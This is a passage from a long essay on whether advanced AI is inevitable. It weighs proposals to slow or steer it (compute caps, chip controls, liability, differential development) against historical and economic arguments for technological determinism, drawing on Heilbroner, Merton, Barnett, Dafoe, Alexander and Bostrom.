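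A more serious difficulty is that part of the economists' case depends on AI making mistakes. They argue that a machine working alone must be almost flawless, whereas an adviser can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, so AI will often do better as a collaborator than as a replacement. That argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. If AI eventually does a mechanic's whole job better than a mechanic with an AI assistant, keeping the mechanic will require a political decision to accept worse work.

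### Refusing to build AGI

Acemoglu wants developers to aim at something other than AGI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to ban it, at least until people know how to control it. In "The choice before us", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate".

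He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one kind of task, and a highly capable system can answer questions on any subject without being able to act by itself. Developers could therefore keep building very useful tools without combining all three properties.

In *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre bases his plan on the fact that the most powerful AI needs enormous amounts of computation on chips that are extremely hard to make. Unlike software, these chips can't be cheaply copied or easily moved across borders. He compares them to enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, because AI techniques are widely known. They disagree about whether knowledge is enough to build such AI, which would make a ban hopeless,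 or whether a developer also needs a hundred thousand rare chips, which inspectors could count.

Chips also have an advantage over uranium because manufacturers can build controls into them. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working when its licence runs out. A regulator that renewed the licence in small steps could switch off a dangerous model by withholding the next renewal.

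Aguirre would use such controls to enforce two limits. No AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, counting both training and running the model, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ operations. He believes only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate in the checks, because so few firms make the hardware.

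Aguirre admits that computation is an imperfect measure of capability and that better algorithms may achieve the same results with less of it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over four years, and far more organisations could afford to train it. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limits on computation or find another way to identify dangerous systems.

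Aguirre does not claim that one company or country can easily stop alone. The United States and China would each have to decide against superintelligence and then agree on how to verify each other's compliance. He supposes that the desire to stop has already become widespread and powerful. He therefore makes a reasonable case that governments could enforce a ban if they wanted one, but he does not show that they will want one.

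In a 2025 essay for The Guardian, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that technology comes from deliberate choices that people make under powerful pressures, and that people can change those pressures too. Lovely is responding to a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "Technology happens because it is possible." Altman was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb.

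Lovely's 2026 book *Obsolete* describes AGI as a machine that produces labour itself, whereas earlier machines produced goods or services. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, Lovely writes that companies' unprecedented spending is the best reason to think they might succeed in building it, and also the best reason to think nobody can stop them. Yet Lovely came to see stopping as "ambitious, but eminently achievable" after studying the Nuclear Freeze movement, which the book credits with changing President Reagan's mind on arms control. The spending also creates a weakness that could support Lovely's argument, because such an expensive project depends on investors, power companies and local planning authorities, any of which can withdraw.

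Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, notes that the issue divides people in strange ways. Elon Musk has sided with a service workers' union against the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen. Such an alliance might get a law passed, because it reaches voters neither party could win over alone, but it might also collapse once its members had to agree on what the law should say.

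### Talent, money and liability

Controlling chips is one proposed way to steer AI, but others are easier to use without a treaty. Few people know how to lead the training of a frontier model, so researchers who refuse to do certain work can slow a company down. Acemoglu ends his Prospect essay by reminding researchers that their choices have social and ethical consequences. Researchers' bargaining power will shrink if AI takes over AI research, but it had not disappeared by October 2026, when people at Google DeepMind were still involved in most code changes.

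Public money mostly affects AI's direction and use. Governments pay for much of the health care and education in rich countries, so they can buy tools that help nurses and teachers take on harder work rather than tools meant to replace them. Grants can also support research with no obvious customer. But a government can't slow a company with plenty of private capital simply by spending money on something else.

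Liability changes what a company stands to lose. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes strict liability for the developers and operators of any highly capable, general and autonomous system, meaning they would pay for the harm it does even if they were careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any one of those responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe.

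Lawmakers could introduce such a rule quickly because they would not need to write a technical standard for every danger. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of damages deters it much less from risking a catastrophe than from risking an ordinary accident. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no court to hear the case. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm, and would add licences and court orders that stop dangerous work before anyone gets hurt.

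### Why the order of arrival matters

Even if Aguirre and Lovely are wrong and people will eventually build every powerful technology that is possible, the order in which they build them could still matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the safer ones arrive first, an approach he called differential technological development.

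In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed this idea alongside a "technological completion conjecture", the claim that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Someone who accepts the conjecture is close to a determinist about whether people will build a technology, but can still believe that people have a real choice about when they build technologies and in what order.

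If a tool for designing deadly viruses arrived in 10 years, and a system that could detect and contain any new outbreak arrived in 15, the world would be unprotected for five years. If each of those years carried a 2% chance of a catastrophe that the world might not survive, the total risk would be almost 10%. Extra funding that brought the protective system forward by five years would remove that risk, even though the world would have the same two technologies by the fifteenth year either way.

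In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They distinguished safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, from defensive technologies, which limit the damage it can do, and from substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk. For AI, a method for detecting deception in a model would be a safety technology, and better network security would be a defensive one. Aguirre's passive or narrow tools would be substitutes for AGI.

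Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put more weight on the accelerating half of the principle in a 2023 essay on "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. Acceleration is much easier because one funder or company can speed up a defence without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires rivals to wait as well.

The principle is useful only to the extent that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. An AI system that finds software flaws helps both the defenders who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it easier to sell, which may bring more money into the AI race. Even if people classify technologies correctly, the principle may not favour slowing AI. Bostrom saw a reason to want superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology,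 because a safe superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology's dangers, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. He weighed this against the value of extra time to learn how to control superintelligence.

### Shared responsibility and convenient inevitability

If these levers work even partly, the people who hold them have some responsibility for how they use them. Pope Leo XIV took up this subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), in which he denies that technology is neutral. If AI's design already favours some purposes over others, the people who design and fund it must answer for its effects, as well as its users.

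According to the Vatican's summary, humanity must choose whether to make technology and progress the only principles of its civilisation or to put human dignity at the centre. The Pope contrasts the Tower of Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem. He says AI has no experiences, values or feelings and should not take over human responsibility. He is especially concerned that machines may automate life-and-death decisions in war. The summary calls protecting humanity a "common and shared responsibility" and urges people not to be resigned spectators.

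This is well suited as an exhortation to a church with more than a billion members, but the moral claim needs an account of how responsibility is shared, because a parent in Manila and the head of an AI company do not have equal shares. Acemoglu is more specific, saying that the technology sector is making the choices and the rest of society is allowing it to. Both groups can be at fault, but voters who fail to demand a law have done something different from executives who know the risk and take it.

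The historian Yuval Noah Harari accuses the people driving the AI revolution of lightening their own responsibility by calling its outcome inevitable. He was speaking to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, around 20 August 2026 (cnyes, *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*; translated in 数智奔流, *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧*, October 2026). Beddoes had recently interviewed Elon Musk, who predicted that within ten years AI would far surpass people and that people would have little control over it. Harari agreed that AI might well be smarter than people by then, but he said that this was not inevitable and that people were still in control in 2026.

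Harari also found it inconsistent that Musk expects AI to take over within ten years yet worries that immigration will cause a civil war in Britain in twenty. He suggested that people who really believed they were about to lose control of the planet would not spend much time on what might happen ten years later.

This is a fair point about Musk, but it does not refute his forecast. A claim can be convenient for the person who makes it and still be true, so judging whether AI's arrival is inevitable requires other evidence. Harari's charge is stronger as a moral argument, because even if somebody was certain to build a dangerous system, the people who did build it chose to take part and decided how careful to be.

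Harari fears that responsibility will become even harder to assign if governments let AI systems own and run companies. A human chief executive who considers breaking the law to save a firm has to weigh the risk of prison. An AI chief executive would not fear prison, and the people who profited could say that the decision was not theirs. Aguirre's proposal to make executives personally liable would work only if a person remained in charge.

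### "If we don't, someone else will"

People inside AI laboratories often defend their work on more specific grounds than inevitability. According to Lovely in Obsolete, they reason that if they don't build AGI, someone else will, and less responsibly. This is a stronger form of the replaceability argument, in which a careful developer who takes a careless one's place does good, not merely no harm.

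An example with invented numbers shows when that is true. Suppose somebody will build AGI whatever one careful laboratory does. If the laboratory stays among the leaders, the risk of disaster is 10%. If it leaves on principle, worse firms take the lead and the risk rises to 12%. Staying therefore keeps the risk two percentage points lower.

That calculation leaves out the laboratory's effect on the speed of the race. Its successes may push rivals to release their models sooner and persuade investors to put more money into the field, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. Suppose this effect raises the risk with the laboratory in the race from 10% to 13%. The risk without the laboratory is still 12%, so it would make the world safer by leaving.

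AGI was equally certain to arrive in both versions, so its inevitability can't decide whether the laboratory should stay. That depends on whether the laboratory's care reduces the risk by more than its effect on the race increases it. In this example its care reduces the risk by two points, so staying is better only if its effect on the race adds less than two.

Real laboratories can't measure either effect to within a percentage point, but they can look for relevant evidence, such as whether rivals copy their safety practices or respond to their product launches by bringing forward their own. They are also poor judges of the result, since their owners and staff make a great deal of money if the laboratory stays. Laboratories usually have options besides staying as they are or leaving, such as releasing less or campaigning for rules that also bind their rivals. Amodei, who says that the size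 of the risk depends on people's choices, asked for such rules when Anthropic delayed its training run.

Some philosophers think that even a correct comparison would leave something out. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who has young children and can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their consequences, would tell George to take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would be developed more slowly.

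Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He thought people have a special responsibility for their own actions, different from any responsibility they have for what others do. Under utilitarianism, George must treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation that depends largely on other people's plans. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and the commitments he lives by.

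The strongest reply is that the stakes seem too high for anyone's integrity to outweigh them. If a disaster killed everyone, two percentage points of risk would equal about 160 million deaths on average. An AI researcher who resigned anyway might seem to care more about avoiding personal wrongdoing than about other people's lives. Those who agree with Williams can answer that a researcher may not impose a 10% risk of death on people who never consented to it, even to spare them a risk of 12%. People who accept all the same estimates can still disagree about whether a person may do a wrong to prevent a larger one.

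George's case is also easier than an AI researcher's in one respect. Williams stipulated that George would work more slowly than his replacement, so taking the job would certainly delay the weapons. A gifted researcher who joins an AI company out of concern for safety may speed up its work and grow more attached to its success each year. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore needs to keep checking that they are still doing something their replacement would not, and to decide in advance what would make them leave.

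## Does technology follow a path that nobody chooses?

The excuse "if we don't, someone else will" works only if someone else really would. Competition is one reason to expect that. An older reason applies even without rivals. Inventions build on earlier inventions, so each one becomes possible at a certain time, and someone is likely to notice.

### Heilbroner's grand avenue

The classic statement of this idea is *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), by the economist Robert Heilbroner. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. This assumes the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and Heilbroner agreed. He thought the conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so no society could reach nuclear power, for example, before it had electricity.

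He offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time, as if they were working along one frontier of knowledge. Technology also seldom leaps ahead. For example, nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. And he believed that many scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years later.

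Heilbroner saw two constraints behind this evidence. People can't build what they don't understand, or what they lack the skill and equipment to make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries also have to be able to adapt to a new machine, which takes specialised firms and a lot of capital.

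These limits on knowledge and skill set the earliest date at which an invention can arrive. They explain why nobody built a factory steam engine in Roman times, but not why somebody had to build one as soon as it was possible. A determinist must also show that the invention had to arrive by a certain date.

Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies on the question and said that his evidence made the idea plausible without proving it. He limited the sequence to societies that wanted to develop technology for production, and he thought that rewards and incentives partly determined where those societies applied it. Interchangeable parts, for instance, appeared first in France and then independently in England, but failed in both for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions.

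Heilbroner was even more cautious about whether machines determine what kind of society develops. The Soviet Union and the United States had similar factories but different political systems, so he thought Marx should have said that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He called his position "soft determinism", borrowing the phrase from the philosopher William James. He also thought that determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which markets and science had released technical change but "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary".

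### Inventions made more than once

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected the best-known evidence on simultaneous invention. Kelly (2010) recounts in *Convergence* that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. Their 1922 list has 148 entries, including calculus, the steamboat (which has five claimants) and the discovery of Neptune. They asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once the railway and the electric motor existed.

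In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as saying that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Part of his evidence was that other scientists later made many of the discoveries that Henry Cavendish had left unpublished. Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

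Numbers like these leave out the discoveries that were possible at the time but that everybody missed, so they don't show that if one person misses a discovery, another will make it. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed why this matters in 1963 by imagining 1,000 people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples. The chance that exactly *k* people reach for a given apple is about 1/(e × *k*!), where e is roughly 2.718. About 184 apples will have two people reaching for them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four, which is close to Merton's figures, but about 368 will have nobody reaching for them.

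Some discoveries are easier to make than others, so the match does not prove that science works like this. But it does show that a long list of multiple discoveries is compatible with a great deal of luck. If Price's picture is roughly right, scientists miss more than a third of the available discoveries the first time round. Those remain available, so somebody may well make them later, but we can't say when.

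Merton himself made a similar point in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). We usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so we don't know how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if funders paid for only one team, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

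The dates in Ogburn and Thomas's list are also further apart than "simultaneous" suggests. In 1755 Immanuel Kant proposed that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, and Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the same in 1796. Blaise Pascal found a theorem about hexagons in 1639, and others found it again around 1720 and in 1820. Repetition after such long gaps is good evidence that people would have found these ideas eventually, but poor evidence that they would have done so in any particular decade.

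Most of the entries are also scientific discoveries, not machines. INSEAD Knowledge describes a newer method based on finding "paper twins", similar articles that share credit for a discovery. The method works less well for inventions because a patent usually goes to only one inventor. Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray filed a document describing a nearly identical design. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Western Union owned the rights to Gray's invention, and its legal fight with Bell Telephone cost millions of dollars before Bell's side won in 1879. Without Bell, Americans would probably have had the telephone just as soon, but a different company might have controlled it.

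Bostrom's technological completion conjecture goes well beyond this historical record, since it covers every important basic capability. Bostrom noted that it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or people might continue doing research and simply never develop it. The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so it might imply that people will eventually fly faster than sound, but not that they will do so in jets. It sets no date, and it assumes that research continues. A catastrophe caused by one technology could end that research, so the order in which technologies arrive could determine whether people ever obtain the rest.

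### The stream and the valley

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest recent case for a fixed path in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity is less like a ship's captain than like "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which barriers can only delay. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by advertising jobs there. Fortune reported that Besiroglu had earlier co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI's progress and likely effects.

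Barnett and colleagues begin their argument with the "tech tree", in which each technology unlocks others. The image comes from a 1980 board game, according to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*. They say that people discover this tree rather than design it, and that inventions tend to follow soon after their prerequisites. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train an AI model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

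But some inventions came very late. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay, points out that the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for almost two centuries.

A determinist can answer that some prerequisite must have been missing. This is often true, and Drebbel did lack good propulsion and a way to keep a crew alive underwater for long. But after any delay, a determinist can easily find something that was missing. Testing the claim would require listing the prerequisites in advance and saying how soon the invention should follow.

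Another problem with the GPT-4 example is that the model's prerequisites also depended on people's decisions. Drago mentions Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the donors who funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, expecting no return. Drago believes such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can know that, since we can't observe a world in which Google kept its design secret. Still, the computing power "available" for a model depends partly on how much somebody is willing to spend, so we can't infer much from the two-year gap about how much earlier or later GPT-4 could have arrived.

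### Carts, llamas and the Aztecs

Barnett and colleagues' second body of evidence comes from societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been isolated from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that problems often have only one efficient solution, and compare this to evolution, which produced similar camera-like eyes in vertebrates and in squid and octopuses.

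Drago replies with the example of the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently. People in Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztecs and the Maya, put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no carts.

Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas used llamas to carry goods but never to pull carts. Wheelbarrows are the better argument, since a flat, paved road is an ideal place to use one, whereas on steep mountain paths a pack animal may well be more useful than a cart.

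The wheel partly supports both sides. People separated by an ocean had the same idea, which supports Barnett and colleagues on invention. But the idea did not lead Mesoamericans to build what seems to us its most obvious application, which supports Drago on use. The comparison with eyes is similarly mixed. Vertebrates and octopuses both have a lens and a retina, but the nerve fibres in our eyes run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. An octopus's nerve fibres run behind those cells, so it has no such blind spot.

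A list of civilisations also overstates the number of independent cases. Societies borrow technologies much more often than they invent them, and peoples across Europe, Asia and North Africa were in contact for thousands of years. If the wheel spread from one place to many of them, their use of it counts as a single invention.

### Which societies count as evidence

A determinist might dismiss the missing carts by saying that the Aztecs and Maya were not advanced enough for us to learn much from them about modern technology. Matthijs Maas, who studies how technologies have diverged in history, objects to this argument in *No True Scotland*. The title alludes to the man who says that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, when shown one who does, replies that no true Scotsman would.

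Maas examines several ways of deciding which societies were truly technological. One is to look for monuments, roads and standing armies. But if we call a society a civilisation only when it has these things, all civilisations developed them by definition. Another is to look for great art that has lasted, which favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that dwarfed almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down. A third is to count only the societies that outlasted their rivals, but we then learn little about what else was possible.

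The most defensible test of whether a society counts as evidence is whether its technology led towards the industrial revolution. Heilbroner took a similar view in a later essay that Maas quotes, writing that technical change looks more contingent before capitalism because no economic "force field" was guiding it. Maas replies that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, with explanations including coal, population, metalworking, printing and a culture of improvement. We therefore don't know which earlier technologies were necessary. For this reason, Maas would admit evidence from a wide range of societies and weigh each case, while granting that we can probably learn more about our own society from recent ones.

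This is a sensible rule, and Barnett and colleagues have particular reason to accept it. Modern countries trade and read one another's research, so they hardly count as separate experiments. Evidence about isolated societies has to come mostly from the distant past, which is why Barnett and colleagues turned to the Aztecs. They can't use the Aztecs' street grids as evidence of convergence and then dismiss their lack of carts as too old to count.

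A similar difficulty arises with technologies that people have avoided. Barnett and colleagues say that societies can give up a technology when good substitutes exist, as with nuclear power, but not when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They argue that human cloning is not a counterexample, because its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear. Drago calls this position unfalsifiable, since any technology that people give up can be said afterwards not to have offered a big or quick enough advantage. That is too strong, because Barnett and colleagues could specify in advance how big and how quick the advantage has to be. But they haven't done so, which makes it hard to say what would prove them wrong.

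### Why full automation might win

In the last step of the argument, which concerns AI itself, Barnett and colleagues imagine two ways to improve room cleaning. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any people. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so machines that replace workers will eventually be far more competitive than tools that assist them. On this view, developers who aim at assistance, as Acemoglu recommends, would only leave automation to someone else.

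This is a good reason to expect that somebody will want to build such machines, but a weaker one to expect that the machines will take every job. In a discussion under Kulveit's post in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Barnett himself suggested that people might still earn money in work such as childcare, where customers may prefer a human.

Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, thinks tools that assist people might keep up with full automation. These tools have more potential customers, so their makers could learn faster, much as solar panel makers cut costs by producing more panels. But he admits this is speculative. Part of his argument also relied on AI agents being clumsy in 2025, and that part has weakened as agents have improved.

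Even if full automation is inevitable, its effects on people are not. Drago quotes Barnett's estimate of a two-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 100 years. Barnett still expects most people to live well on investments, welfare, family support or charity. Whether they do will depend on who owns the machines and how governments tax them. In *Human agency at stake*, senyakk accepts that automation is coming but argues that people can still decide where, how fast and for whose benefit to use it.

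### Eventually is not a date

People who argue that nobody chooses technology's path often infer from "somebody will build it eventually" that nothing we do will change when it arrives. This doesn't follow, just as the fact that everybody dies eventually doesn't mean that medicine can't postpone death. A technology could arrive eventually under every policy, but in 2035 under one and 2085 under another. Neither claim implies anything about what form the technology will take or how people will use it.

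Barnett and colleagues argue mostly for something like the first statement, but they also say that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and way "regardless of what choices we make now". They concede that delay or regulation may be possible, and their job advertisement asks engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If engineers can bring automation forward, its date is not fixed. Barnett has also defended faster AI development because earlier medical breakthroughs could save billions of lives. On his view, then, the date matters a great deal, and people who think that extra years would make AI safer can use the same reasoning to argue for delay. One commenter on Kulveit's post observed that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can stop by braking or by hitting a wall, so the way an outcome is reached can matter too.

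*Water Above the Ocean*, another reply, accepts a good deal of determinism. It says, for example, that growing rice encourages cooperation because farmers have to share irrigation, whereas a family can grow wheat by itself. But it points out that although water runs downhill, much of it is still in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years.

The writer's best example is the end of British rule. Even if America, Canada, Australia and India were all bound to become independent, they did so in different ways. America fought a war, Canada and Australia separated gradually, and in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The writer accepts that delay does harm too, and expects people to die if unions hold up self-driving cars. The writer's objection is that the founders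 of Mechanize present themselves as powerless over the course of technology while they work to speed it up.

The historical evidence for convergence is strongest for broad kinds of technology. Farming, writing and the state each arose in more than one place, and it is reasonable to think any civilisation that kept doing science would eventually try to automate mental work. The evidence that technologies converge on a particular form is weaker. One scholar whom Heilbroner cites counted 21 basically different means of flying, so even if flight was inevitable, the aeroplane may not have been. The evidence for convergence on dates and uses is weaker still, given Hero's steam device and the wheeled toys. We can't tell from this evidence whether AI that can replace most workers has to arrive in the 2030s, or whether a few companies have to build it as general-purpose agents.

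Kulveit, an AI researcher, raises a more basic objection to the stream and the valley. The comparison assumes that humanity will always be as poorly coordinated as it is now, but people's ability to act together can grow. Kulveit sees a long-term trend towards better coordination and thinks that a civilisation able to form and carry out intentions could choose its path through the tech tree. Heilbroner allowed for the same possibility in 1967, when he wrote that determinism would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology.

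The obvious difficulty is that humanity might need a century or more to become that well coordinated, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kulveit therefore describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless as fast as possible. If Kulveit is right, slowing AI down would be useful even to someone who is sure it can't be stopped, because it would give people more time to build those tools.

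## Does competition force companies and states to keep going?

Even if each technology becomes possible at a certain time, somebody still has to build it and others have to adopt it. Competition is the usual explanation for why they do. A company that ignores a profitable machine may lose its customers to a rival, and a state that ignores a powerful weapon may lose a war. On this account, people make all the decisions, but competition determines which ones last.

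### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe worked out the fullest version of this idea in 2015. He called it military-economic adaptationism, because he thinks military and economic competition selects for societies that adopt effective technologies. He restated it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, by which time he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

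Dafoe complains that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" dismissively. He uses it for a family of claims, some much milder than others.

Dafoe thinks the easiest of these claims to accept is "technological politics", the idea that people pursue political goals through design. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. "Technological momentum" means that a large system becomes hard to change once people have invested in it. Americans who built spread-out cities around the car now find it hard to create dense centres for pedestrians. Both claims leave plenty of room for choice, at least for whoever designs the system at the start, and Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate how often momentum locks in a bad technology.

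Some twentieth-century writers went much further and described technology almost as an agent. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people serve. Jacques Ellul thought that *la technique*, his term for whatever works best, puts pressure on people's choices. Constructivists replied that historians who look closely at how a technology developed find only people with interests and ideas, never the Machine. Dafoe's theory avoids this objection because it assumes only that people compete.

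A constructivist might say that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe answers that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others come under pressure to adopt it too. Those that refuse risk losing their resources to the group that has it, so the technology spreads either way.

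This can happen without anyone being forced to adopt anything, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 of 100 equal-sized societies adopt a technology that makes them grow two percentage points faster each year, and the other 90 refuse it forever. After 100 years the adopters have about 45% of the world's wealth, and after 200 years about 85%. Each society chose freely every year, but somebody who knew the growth rates could have predicted the result.

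Dafoe thinks this is why determinists and constructivists can both be right. Constructivists study particular decisions through interviews and archives, where they find rival visions and dead ends. Someone who compares whole centuries finds buildings getting taller, transport getting faster and societies using more energy. Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth within a decade of being devastated in the Second World War. Individual choices can also produce a regular pattern, as when commuters each decide when to leave home and the rush hour still comes at the same time every day.

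He treats his theory as a special case of a more general one, "sociotechnical selectionism", in which people try many combinations of machines and social arrangements and only some of those combinations survive. Selection can come from war and trade, but also from the tastes of bicycle riders, so the general theory can include constructivist accounts.

Competition can select only for features that affect who wins. An army may need rifles, but if two designs are equally good, its generals can choose either. The theory therefore explains little about the form a technology takes. Competition can also favour a technology that doesn't make people better off. Dafoe points to evidence that the median person's health and welfare fell after societies adopted farming, which nevertheless spread across most of the world.

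Selection by growth is also slow. In the invented example, the adopters took more than a century to control most of the world's wealth. Competition can force governments to adopt AI within a few years only if it works mainly through expectations. Leaders will race because they believe that the technology will give their rivals a decisive advantage. They may be wrong about that, or about whether anyone can control it, so they could race even if the technology would not help a rival defeat them.

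Some critics say that describing AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of the power to imagine alternatives. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what is possible, so that they can work where their efforts will last. He also believes that the ideas and character of a few individuals matter enormously in a crisis, which is partly why he left academic research to advise DeepMind's leaders. This belief is consistent with his theory if competition sometimes leaves several options open, but as an executive at one of the competing companies, he also has an interest in holding it.

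### When nobody wants the result

"Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, is the most popular statement of how competition can leave everyone worse off. Moloch was an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children in exchange for victory in war. Alexander borrowed the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem and used it for situations he calls multipolar traps.

In one of Alexander's examples, rats arrive on a fertile island and have time to make art. They multiply until food is scarce. Groups that give up art to spend more time looking for food leave more descendants, so eventually no artists are left. The rats are no better fed than before, because all their rivals have made the same sacrifice. He sees the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and parents who both work to outbid other families for houses near good schools.

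He gives several reasons why life has not become as bad as this suggests. People sometimes have more resources than they need to survive. Exploitation has physical limits, since an exhausted worker produces less. Companies and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters to some extent. And people can coordinate, usually through enforceable laws or social norms.

Alexander fears that technology will weaken most of these protections. A coffee plantation has to offer conditions that its workers will accept, but once robots can pick the coffee, it loses that reason to treat people well. His remedy is to build a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the destructive competition. That remedy could make a race worse, because every developer that believes its own values are good has a reason to build it first.

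A reply on the blog Nintil calls Alexander too pessimistic and says that niceness can triumph if people are only 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. This may be true where decent people can recognise cheats and refuse to deal with them. It is less reassuring where one selfish competitor can take over the market, because the outcome then depends more on the most selfish competitor than on how selfish people are on average.

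Another of Alexander's examples does not depend on selfishness. He imagines a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Everybody hates the rules, but each person obeys because they expect the others to enforce them. If everyone expected the others to stop, they could all stop at once. So people's expectations of one another can sustain a trap even when it benefits nobody.

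### A model of the race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the race to build the first powerful AI with a small mathematical model. Each of *n* teams has a capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

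Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

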